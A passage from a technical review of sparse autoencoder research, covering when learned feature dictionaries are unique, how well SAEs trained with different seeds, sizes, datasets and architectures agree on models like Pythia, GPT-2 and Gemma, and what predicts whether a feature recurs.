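The data must also contain varied combinations of features. If two features always occurred together in the same proportion, no method could separate them. Hillar and Sommer prove that *k* + 1 random examples of every combination of *k* directions are enough. For 16 features with three active, this means 560 combinations and 2,240 examples. For an SAE with 16,384 latents and 20 active, there are about 10⁶⁶ combinations, far more than any dataset could cover.

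These requirements are sufficient but not necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that some or all of the true directions can be recovered from noisy data even if far fewer combinations appear, the spark condition fails or the assumed dictionary is too large. Nelson and colleagues impose conditions only on combinations that occur. If two SAEs reconstruct well, have nearly perpendicular directions within any two observed combinations taken together, and see sufficiently varied data, their dictionaries and activations must nearly match. (They strengthened their assumption about variety after finding it too weak while checking the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.) The guaranteed match becomes exact only as the reconstruction error goes to zero, which never happens with real SAEs.

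### Recovering features that are known

With synthetic data, one can check whether an SAE finds an answer that is known to be unique. Song and colleagues drew 16 random directions in eight dimensions and generated 50,000 vectors, each a combination of three of them. This satisfies the spark condition and supplies over 20 times the 2,240 examples. TopK SAEs with 16 latents and the correct *k* reached a matched mean cosine of 0.97 with the true directions. Standard SAEs, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, reached 0.63. Two random dictionaries would score about 0.6 in so few dimensions, so the standard SAEs hardly did better than chance. For both types, agreement between SAEs trained from five different seeds ended up close to their agreement with the true directions.

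Song and colleagues explain the success of TopK with a "round-trip" argument. If the encoder recovers every *k*-sparse code from its decoded vector, no two codes can decode to the same vector, so the spark condition holds. Taken literally, an SAE with more latents than dimensions can't do this once *k* is at least 2. When only one latent is active, the encoder would have to return zero for all the others. If it did this for every latent, the encoder matrix times the decoder matrix would be the identity, which is impossible because the product's rank is too low. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves more generally that no encoder with one linear step and one nonlinearity can recover every sparse code from fewer dimensions. This is a worst-case result, and such an encoder can still recover most codes.

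A weak encoder may also damage the dictionary trained alongside it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares SAEs with algorithms that search for the best sparse code for each sample. On data with 50 to 200 features, the SAEs recovered the features less well, even with enough dimensions for the classical theory to guarantee exact recovery. A trained SAE's dictionary, even with a better encoder, still did worse than a method that had learned its own dictionary.

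Nelson and colleagues separated some of these causes in a larger test, with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. Pairs of TopK SAEs with different seeds had a mean matched cosine of only 0.61, and the sets of latents they activated on the same input overlapped by 11%. One reason was that the true features could be negative but TopK activations normally can't. An SAE therefore needs two latents with opposite directions to represent one feature, and 4,096 latents are only half as many as it needs. Allowing negative activations raised the cosine to 0.94 and the overlap to 49%. A conventional sparse-coding algorithm reached an overlap of 91% with the same dictionaries, so most of the remaining disagreement came from the encoder. With an encoder that refines its output in five steps, the cosine was 0.999 and the overlap 99.7%.

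The five-step encoder almost solved the synthetic problem, but on real activations from Pythia 160M it lowered the mean cosine from 0.86 to 0.80, even though it improved the reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem.

The right dictionary size is also unknown in practice. Song and colleagues tested both kinds of error, with eight features active at a time:

| | Agreement with truth | Agreement between seeds |
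|---|---|---|
| 160 latents for 80 features | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 latents for 800 features | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first case, each run found good versions of nearly all the true features, but it also had spare latents. Several latents could match the same feature, and these extra versions differed between seeds. In the second case, the dictionary was too small. The scores there are less impressive than they look, because in a very similar experiment in 20 dimensions, the scores were 0.74 and 0.62, while random directions would have scored about 0.66 and 0.53.

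Language models probably have more features than any dictionary can hold, and some are much more common than others. Song and colleagues imitated this by dividing 800 features into ten clusters of unequal frequency. The number of latents a cluster received grew roughly as the cluster's frequency to the power 1.4, so a cluster twice as common received about 2.6 times as many. A single dictionary can therefore have too many latents for common topics and too few for rare ones. In another model with 400,000 features, frequently active latents matched better between seeds than rarely active ones.

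### When the wrong features fit better

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that the training loss can favour a false dictionary over the true one, whereas in the cases so far the true dictionary would at least have been a good solution. The paper studies the effect of L0, the average number of active latents, which the researcher sets directly or through a sparsity penalty.

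Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest model has five perpendicular features, each active 40% of the time, so two are active on average. The first is positively correlated with each of the others. At an L0 of 2, the SAE learned the true features. At an L0 of 1.8, training moved it away from them even though it had started from them, and the other four latents each took on a small component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative too. They note that a latent for French poetry might in this way acquire a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

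In a model with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with the right L0 again learned the features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but with an L0 of 5, all were mixtures of features. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. A proof for a simplified case shows that the true dictionary is not even a local minimum when L0 is too low. The damage can persist after L0 is corrected. An SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training did not fully recover, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 did.

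A variation on an example in their proof shows why this happens. Suppose two perpendicular features always have strength 1 when present. The first occurs alone in 40% of inputs and together with the second in another 40%, while the second never occurs alone. An SAE that has one latent for each feature but can activate only one latent per input misses the second feature whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. If it instead has one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of both, its error is zero.

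Features that occur only when another feature is present cause problems for dictionary learning even with a perfect encoder and no fixed limit on active latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) analyses ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty. For example, suppose "base64", a way of writing data as text, and "digits in base64" are perpendicular features of strength 1. Representing both with separate latents gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the input just as well and gives a penalty of only √2 ≈ 1.41.

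Dorrell derives a general condition from this kind of reasoning. It uses each latent's activations after subtracting their mean and rescaling them so that the lowest value is −1. For two latents at an angle θ, −cos θ must lie within the range of the second latent's rescaled activations while the first is off. If the second is always off when the first is off, this range contains only −1, so cos θ must be 1 and the two directions are identical. An ideal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general feature and a separate special case of it. It will instead contain something like "base64 digits" and "other base64".

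This could explain the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues saw as dictionaries grew, even if the model itself has a general base64 feature. Dorrell finds that in the limit of an extremely wide dictionary, every ray of data gets its own latent, so the splitting has no natural end. Real SAEs satisfied the conditions on their training data but increasingly violated them on more distant data, so which features are optimal depends on the text as well as the model.

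### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

The theory above assumes that each concept is a single direction. Some concepts, such as years or colours, vary continuously, and their activations lie along a curve or surface called a feature manifold. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points on a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent covered an arc, and adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly. If the points are evenly spread, rotating all the arcs by the same angle gives a dictionary that is exactly as good, so the latents are not unique even though the circle is.

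Such tiling can also use up a dictionary's latents. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million of them represented only 3 million features. They leave open whether this happens in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss soon stopped improving.

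Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents spans the space containing the manifold. In *shattering*, separate latents cover separate regions. In *dilution*, many latents cover overlapping regions. They built 48 manifolds of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and helices, placed them in 128 dimensions, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sparse mixtures. Capture was best with about four active latents, while fewer led to shattering and more led to dilution.

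On layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, all five SAE types tested needed many more latents to reconstruct a manifold than it had dimensions. In most of the SAEs, some latents responded to the last digit of a calendar year, and so fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that different seeds may find different but equally valid tilings of a manifold, or different bases for the same space. Their main experiments show the tiling but don't compare seeds. If this suggestion is right, individual latents should vary across seeds while the subspace they cover recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduce this effect in a synthetic model.

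### Agreement on real activations

Song and colleagues then measured how well SAEs trained with different seeds agree on language models, where the true features are unknown. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M (three seeds) and with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B (two seeds), using 500 million tokens each.

| SAE type | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
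| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK (fixes the *average* number of active latents) | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated (decides separately whether and how strongly a latent fires) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK (nested dictionaries of several sizes) | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal (a penalty that gradually approaches a count of active latents) | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.47 | 0.57 |

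These results are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels for each SAE type and chose the one with the highest agreement. Little of the agreement is due to chance, because the vectors have so many dimensions. On Pythia, the standard and JumpReLU SAEs had many latents that almost never fired, which lowered their averages.

As in the synthetic data, common features were more repeatable. For TopK on Pythia, the mean cosine was 0.51 for latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million and 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700, although these groups contained only 127 and 33 latents. The largest group, about 10,000 latents active on 54 to 1,200 tokens per million, averaged 0.84. Most matched latents also had similar automatic descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of the descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the 83% of pairs with a cosine above 0.58,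 and at 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Pythia 160M had a similar mean cosine between seeds (0.81), but the sets of latents they activated overlapped by only 40%.

### What one can infer from agreement

A model can have true features even when dictionaries trained with different seeds agree poorly. In the synthetic experiment with 160 latents for 80 features, the runs recovered the true features well but agreed much less with each other. Weak encoders and tiled manifolds can also lower agreement when the underlying structure is real.

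High agreement between seeds can overstate how well SAEs recover the true features. In the example with two features and one active latent, all the data lie on two rays, one along the first feature and one along the sum of the two features. Hillar and Sommer's argument for *k* = 1 then implies that every SAE with two latents that reconstructs the data perfectly must learn these two directions. Agreement between seeds would be 1, but agreement with the true features would be about 0.85. Song and colleagues found that agreement between seeds was a practical lower bound on agreement with the true features in their experiments, but the bound fails in this example.

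Something similar may be happening in real SAEs. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues tried TopK SAEs with 20 to 640 active latents, and seeds agreed best at 80. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right number for the same layer is about 200, using BatchTopK SAEs half as wide. They base this on how much the decoder directions overlap, because the overlap was smallest at the true L0 in their toy models. The estimate is rough, and the two sets of SAEs differ in type and size. But if it is close, the most repeatable dictionaries were too sparse to be correct, and training more seeds at the same setting would not have revealed the problem.

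## Retraining a dictionary on the same model

Paulo and Belrose compared TopK SAEs that differed only in their random seed and found that they shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B. The Pythia SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on the first eight billion tokens of the model's training text, while the Llama SAEs had 131,000 latents.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for nine in all. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 58% chance of going unmatched in each of the other SAEs, only 1.3% would go unmatched in all eight. So some latents must recur much more reliably than others, and how often a latent fires explains part of the difference.

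The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with more seeds. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unmatched however many SAEs one trained. However, nine runs is a small sample for this extrapolation.

### Unmatched latents can be interpretable

The disagreement would matter less if the unmatched latents were noise. To check this, Paulo and Belrose had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a short explanation of a latent from 40 examples of text that activates it. The same model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 new passages activate the latent. Half of the passages do, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and half of all latents scored between 0.62 and 0.80.

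Latents with counterparts in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored well. For example, one SAE's latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it, responded to single characters inside longer words and scored 0.56. Another latent, for "the" and similar words in formal and legal language, scored 0.91. Its partner's explanation, about punctuation and short connecting words, scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

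Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs for their extreme contrast, so the examples can't show how common such cases are. They do establish that one training run can learn a readily understandable feature that another run doesn't. The scores measure only how well an explanation predicts when a latent fires, so an unmatched latent with a high score could still be irrelevant to what the model does next.

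### Training settings

Paulo and Belrose also varied the settings one at a time. Overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew and as *k*, the number of active latents, increased. It rose with longer training, so some of the disagreement may come from SAEs that have not finished learning. In Pythia 160M, overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, overlap was higher for SAEs on MLP outputs than for SAEs on the residual stream, but in Pythia it was not.

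Feature absorption is one possible cause of the disagreement. A latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because a more specific latent for "lion" activates instead. Different runs could split inputs between general and specific latents in different ways. Paulo and Belrose doubt that this is the main cause, since longer training increases absorption but makes SAEs trained from different seeds agree more. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, although the usual test for it may not work well on MLP outputs.

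Their explanation is that the training loss has many local minima (solutions that no small change can improve), and the starting weights determine which one a run reaches. The TopK rule may make this worse because it is discontinuous. A latent's activation drops abruptly to zero when another latent pushes it out of the top k.

### Why earlier studies found more agreement

According to Paulo and Belrose, over 90% of latents recurred between seeds on GPT-2 in two earlier studies, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). Paulo and Belrose point out that the SAEs in those studies had fewer latents than their own and used ReLU instead of TopK.

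Dictionary size cannot fully explain the difference. Braun and colleagues started with 46,080 latents, and about 26,000 were still alive in the SAE they examined most closely. Paulo and Belrose used about 36 latents per input dimension, or roughly 27,600 for GPT-2. The matching rule probably isn't the main reason either. Braun and colleagues looked only for each latent's nearest neighbour by decoder cosine, but Paulo and Belrose's overlap hardly changed when they switched to nearest neighbours.

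The SAE type seems to matter more. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose found more overlap for ReLU and Gated SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAE types more broadly, training five SAEs of each type on the residual stream of each of eight models, with four latents per dimension and about 60 active at a time. They excluded dead latents and counted a latent as shared if its best decoder cosine similarity was at least 0.7. TopK SAEs shared 47–67% of their latents and ReLU SAEs 71–84%. The ReLU percentage was higher in every model, by 14 to 29 percentage points.

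This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that standard L1 SAEs agreed less than any other type on Pythia 160M. However, barely active latents lowered that average, and Delisle and Tan excluded dead latents, which could account for much of the difference. An L1 penalty may therefore make properly trained latents more repeatable while leaving more latents almost untrained.

Agreement also depends on what the SAE has to reproduce. Braun and colleagues trained some SAEs "end to end", which means they only had to preserve the model's final predictions, not reconstruct the activations. One such SAE preserved the predictions about as well with 27.5 active latents per token as an ordinary SAE did with 69.4. But its features differed greatly between seeds, and it changed the activations in later layers, which suggests that many sets of directions can lead to the same predictions. When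 the SAE also had to preserve the activations in later layers, the features became similar between seeds again.

### The shared seed in Gemma Scope

The Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed, which can make agreement between them look better than it is. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used Hungarian matching to align latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 and got good results, which Paulo and Belrose question because of the shared seed.

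If two SAEs of the same size start from identical weights, latent 17 in one has the same initial direction as latent 17 in the other. If the SAEs are trained on neighbouring layers, which have similar activations, training will tend to move both latents towards similar features. With separate seeds, a different latent might have learned that feature, or it might have been split across several. If both latents hardly train, they stay near their shared starting direction and match almost perfectly, although neither has learned anything.

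The matches may still be useful for tracing a feature from layer to layer, but they can't show that two independent runs would have found the same features. Showing that requires training SAEs with different seeds, or at least checking how far the matched latents have moved from their common starting point.

### What a larger dictionary adds

Leask and colleagues studied the effect of changing the dictionary size. They call a set of features *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into simpler ones). If small SAEs found part of a canonical set, larger SAEs should keep those features and add new ones.

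To test this, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, which they call *stitching*. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. When they added latents from the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, those whose highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve reconstruction, while closer matches tended to worsen it. They therefore use 0.7 as the threshold for GPT-2. For Gemma Scope they use 0.4, so a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.5 would count as new in GPT-2 but as a variant of an existing latent in Gemma Scope.

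Latents above the threshold can still improve the smaller SAE if they *replace* the latents they resemble. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit. They turned an SAE with 768 latents into one with 1,536 by first adding the new latents and then swapping the groups, and continued in the same way up to 12,288. Both steps improved the reconstruction on average, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

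Some of the swapped groups showed feature splitting, but some latents in the larger SAE resembled *several* latents in the smaller one, as if these had merged. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can cover all nine combinations with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and represent a blue square by activating two of them. A larger SAE can give each combination its own latent. It then activates only one latent per object and incurs a lower sparsity penalty, even though it has learned nothing new.

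Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first to see whether real latents are combinations of this kind. The second SAE split a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and such parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs. So a bigger dictionary contains some new features, but also divides and combines features from smaller ones. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

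Features from small dictionaries often reappear in larger ones. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, compared ReLU SAEs with 2,048 to 8,192 latents on a model that writes chemical formulas. In the model's early layers, the mean maximum cosine similarity was above 0.92. Fewer features recurred in the deeper layers, and they liken this to broad concepts splitting into subtypes.

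### Different training text

Changing the training text can matter more than changing the random seed. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compared TopK SAEs trained on layer 8 of GPT-2, varying one setting at a time. It counted a latent as matched if the highest cosine similarity between its decoder vector and any in the other SAE exceeded a fixed threshold.

| What differed | Latents matched |
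|---|---|
| Text: TinyStories or RedPajama | 6% |
| Text: OpenWebText or TinyStories | 15% |
| Text: OpenWebText or RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: the Pile or RedPajama | 29% |
| Active latents: 16 or 64 | 33–43% |
| SAE type: TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU | 43–60% |
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | 55–56% |
| Seed, with 3,072 latents | 71–83% |

TinyStories consists of simple, synthetic children's stories, while the other three datasets consist largely or entirely of text from the web. A dictionary trained on children's stories unsurprisingly lacks features for legal or technical language. But even the dictionaries trained on the two broadest datasets, the Pile and RedPajama, matched on only 29% of latents, although these SAEs had the same seed. Any advantage from sharing a seed was evidently much too small to make up for the change of text.

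These numbers come from one model and two seeds, and the author warns that they may be somewhat too high because the matching wasn't one-to-one. The looser matching could also help explain why the seed comparisons gave higher figures than Paulo and Belrose's 30% for Llama, which came from a dictionary more than ten times as large. The ranking of text above seed probably doesn't depend on the matching rule, because the gap is so wide.

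The low overlap doesn't mean that the features are artefacts of the text. GPT-2 was the same network throughout, and a dictionary of 12,288 latents has to leave some features out. An SAE reduces its loss most by learning the features that are common in its training text, so SAEs trained on different texts should learn different features. In that case, they would complement one another.

The author had expected larger dictionaries to agree more, because they would come closer to an ideal complete set. Instead, agreement on OpenWebText fell from 83% at 3,072 latents to 66% at 6,144 and 55% at 12,288. The author now suspects that dictionaries of different sizes describe the model at different levels of detail. There may be fewer good ways to choose broad features than narrow ones, which would explain why small dictionaries agree more.

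### Massive activations

Some tokens, often the first in a text, have residual-stream vectors far longer than the others. Attention heads use these tokens as "sinks" for attention that isn't needed elsewhere. The extreme values that make these vectors so long are called *massive activations*. The long vectors point in nearly the same direction. Delisle and Tan examined ten models and found that 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1).

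An SAE can reconstruct one direction in many ways. Let *v* be a unit vector along PC1, and suppose the SAE has to reproduce *av*. A single latent along *v* with activation *a* will do. So will the following two latents, for any direction *u* perpendicular to *v*:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both latents have activation a / (2 cos θ), their components along *u* cancel and the sum is exactly *av*. At θ = 60°, each latent has an activation of *a*. Another run might use a direction perpendicular to both *v* and *u* in place of *u*. It would reconstruct the input equally well, but its latents would have a cosine of only 0.25 with those of the first run. A TopK SAE's objective does not favor any of these solutions. An L1 penalty favors the single latent, because its activation is only *a*, while the pair's activations add up to 2*a*.

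Delisle and Tan found such latents in all ten models and call them *tiles*. Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of the live latents, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. Removing a tile does a lot of damage because its partners' sideways components no longer cancel. Tiles therefore dominate a common measure of importance, which is how much worse the model's predictions become when one latent is set to zero.

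As a remedy, Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and then add the component back. The table shows the percentage of latents shared between seeds before and after this "bypass" for five of the models.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | All latents, before → after | 50 most important, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 48 → 61 | 6 → 99.5 |
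| GPT-2 | 97% | 47 → 44 | 5.5 → 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 66 → 68 | 39.5 → 94.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96% | 63 → 59 | 6 → 92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% | 58 → 61 | 92 → 94.5 |

The bypass greatly changes the top of the ranking but, except in Qwen, has little effect on the dictionary as a whole. Massive activations therefore explain why the latents that seemed most important failed to recur, but not why a third to a half of all latents fail to recur. Paulo and Belrose's figures describe whole dictionaries, so this result does not undermine their main finding.

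The low recurrence of the most important latents also depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced each latent's positive activations with other positive values of that latent, rather than with zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred even without the bypass, although only 27.5% of Pythia 1.4B's did. Leaving the first token out of the evaluation raised GPT-2's original figure from 5.5% to 70%.

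Retraining isn't always necessary. When Delisle and Tan kept the original dictionaries but excluded latents with a noticeable PC1 component from the ranking, 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. They also tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. On Pythia 1.4B, edits based on the original ranking never succeeded, while those based on the corrected ranking succeeded 32% of the time. Editing the matching latents from another seed gave the same success rate.

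Delisle and Tan found the same problem in crosscoders, which are single dictionaries trained on two or more sets of activations at once. They trained TopK crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia 1.4B:

- two identical copies of layer 12;
- two copies of layer 12, with the PC1 component doubled in one;
- layers 12 and 16;
- layer 12 partway through the model's training and at the end.

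Here they ranked latents by their contribution to the reconstruction. Only 3–4% of the top 50 recurred between seeds, compared with 83–93% when PC1 bypassed the crosscoder. Recurrence across the whole dictionary again changed less, from 60–73% to 66–72%. The top latents were unstable even when the two inputs were identical, so a researcher comparing two models or checkpoints could easily mistake an effect of the seed for a difference between them.

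They also counted latents exclusive to one input, meaning that over 90% of the decoder's weight fell on that input. The TopK crosscoders had none. In the checkpoint comparison, 13% of the latents were exclusive to the earlier checkpoint with ReLU and a weak sparsity penalty, but only 0.1% were with a stronger penalty. The number of features that seem unique to one checkpoint therefore depends heavily on the training settings.

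### A useful decomposition or an incomplete list

Paulo and Belrose view a dictionary as a useful decomposition, and they support this view by observing that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. Their evidence clearly shows that a single TopK SAE of the usual size does not provide a complete list of the model's features, but it does not settle whether such a list exists.

Falling agreement between larger dictionaries doesn't rule out that they select from one list of features. Larger selections would overlap more if all features were equally common, but they can overlap less if some are much more common than others. For example, if a model had 3,000 common features that every run finds and a million rare ones from which each run picks at random, two dictionaries of 4,000 latents would share 75% of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,000 would share only 12%, because most of their latents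 would go to rare features. Overlap would increase again only when the dictionaries were large enough to hold a large share of the rare features.

Real dictionaries partly fit this picture, since common features tend to recur more. The results of Leask and colleagues fit it less well. If larger SAEs merge "blue" and "square" into "blue square", they are not just drawing more items from a fixed list. Some latents could represent features that other runs miss, while others represent different ways of dividing the same information.

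The higher agreement of ReLU SAEs isn't conclusive either. An L1 penalty favors some solutions over others that TopK scores equally. Where a single direction is the right description, as with PC1, the penalty favors it. But it also rewards merged features, as Dorrell's base64 example showed, so every run could learn the same wrong features.

On any of these views, a latent's absence from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. Someone who had trained only the second of Paulo and Belrose's SAEs might have concluded that Pythia has no feature for country names in Supreme Court citations, even though the first SAE, trained on the same layer of the same model, has a latent for it.

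## What separates features that return from those that do not

Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs showed that some latents recur much more reliably than others, but nine runs give only a rough estimate of how often each latent recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. All 96 runs used the same billion tokens of web text in the same order, so they differed only in their starting weights.

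### How often each feature returns

Gerasimov and colleagues pick one SAE as the anchor and estimate, for each of its latents, the probability that another training run would produce a similar one. With decoder directions *d*, the estimate for latent i is

p̂ᵢ = (1/N) Σₛ 1{ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼˢ) ≥ 0.7 }

Here s indexes the N = 95 other SAEs and j indexes the latents of SAE s. The indicator 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the anchor has a latent for the phrase "no longer", and 93 of the other SAEs contain a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Then p̂ = 93/95 ≈ 0.98, with a standard error of about 0.015.

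A feature counts as stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (matches in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs) and as unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05 (no more than four matches). The mean p̂ was about 0.75, with 52% of features stable and 10% unstable. A second table in the paper lists 45% and 8% for the same layer and dictionary size, so these percentages are accurate only to within several points.

The mean of 0.75, the average share of the anchor's latents that have a match in another SAE, is comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% and 30%. It is much higher partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compare only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder rows to match. One-to-one matching hardly matters, since Hungarian matching gave nearly the same set of matched features. Gerasimov and colleagues also used dictionaries half and an eighth the size of Paulo and Belrose's, and Paulo and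 Belrose found that smaller dictionaries agreed more.

The model and the site differed too. The site alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in GPT-2's residual stream than in its MLP outputs. Other training details must also matter, because Delisle and Tan's TopK SAEs for GPT-2 were even smaller and shared only 47% of their latents under a similar decoder rule.

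Gerasimov and colleagues then compared SAE types on the same layer. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| SAE type | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
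| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK (one dictionary for several values of *k*) | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less well. TopK SAEs with more active latents reconstructed better but were less stable. Lim and colleagues saw the same trend on Pythia 70M, where 64% of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56% with 128 and almost none with 256. Reconstruction quality alone doesn't determine stability, since JumpReLU reached the same explained variance as the largest TopK setting with a third as many unstable features, although it used 93 active latents instead of 80.

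Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising slowly. Too little training therefore does not explain all unstable features.

The layer and dictionary size also matter, but their effects vary. With 16,384 latents, 22% of features were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 4% at layer 7 to 0.5% at layer 18. Quadrupling the dictionary reduced the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M.

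### What stable and unstable features respond to

Unstable features fire less often. On average, they were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Stable features were also more likely to have very strong activations.

Frequency is nevertheless a poor guide to whether an individual feature will return. Lim and colleagues tried to predict stability from six statistics of a single SAE. They scored each statistic by how often it ranked a random stable feature above a random unstable one, so guessing would score 0.5. Frequency scored 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. However, they left out latents that fired on fewer than about 76 tokens per million. Song and colleagues found that seeds agreed least on latents rarer than that, so frequency may matter most for the latents that were left out.

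The best single predictor was *neighbor crowding*, the mean cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. It scored 0.82 on Pythia 70M and 0.70 on GPT-2, and all six statistics together scored 0.87 on Pythia 70M. Features in crowded regions recurred more. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for rotation. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that need space in every dictionary. Their classifier also worked on other models. After training on Pythia 70M, it scored 0.82 on Pythia 410M, close to the 0.83 of a classifier trained on that model's own features. A single training run could therefore give a researcher a rough idea of which features are stable.

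Gerasimov and colleagues also looked at the variety of tokens that activate each feature. If π(v) is the share of a feature's activations that fall on token v, its token entropy is

H = −Σᵥ π(v) ln π(v)

The entropy of the tokens a feature fires on is 0 if it fires on only one token and about 3 if it fires equally on 20. Both stable and unstable features include some with low entropy and some with high entropy. Stable features ranged from single words and close synonyms to concepts that a text can express in many ways, while unstable ones ranged from punctuation and formatting to short word fragments.

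Automatic explanations differed in the same way. Typical stable features responded to reflexive pronouns or to phrases of purpose such as "so as to", while a typical unstable one responded to words beginning with "Tro". Gerasimov and colleagues counted keywords in the explanations that predicted a feature's activity well. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's explanations and 32% of the stable group's. Even features with a reappearance probability between 0.05 and 0.10 differed from the unstable group, with "phrase" in 21% of their explanations. After seeing 100 labelled explanations, GPT-5 sorted another 100 into stable and unstable with 88% accuracy.

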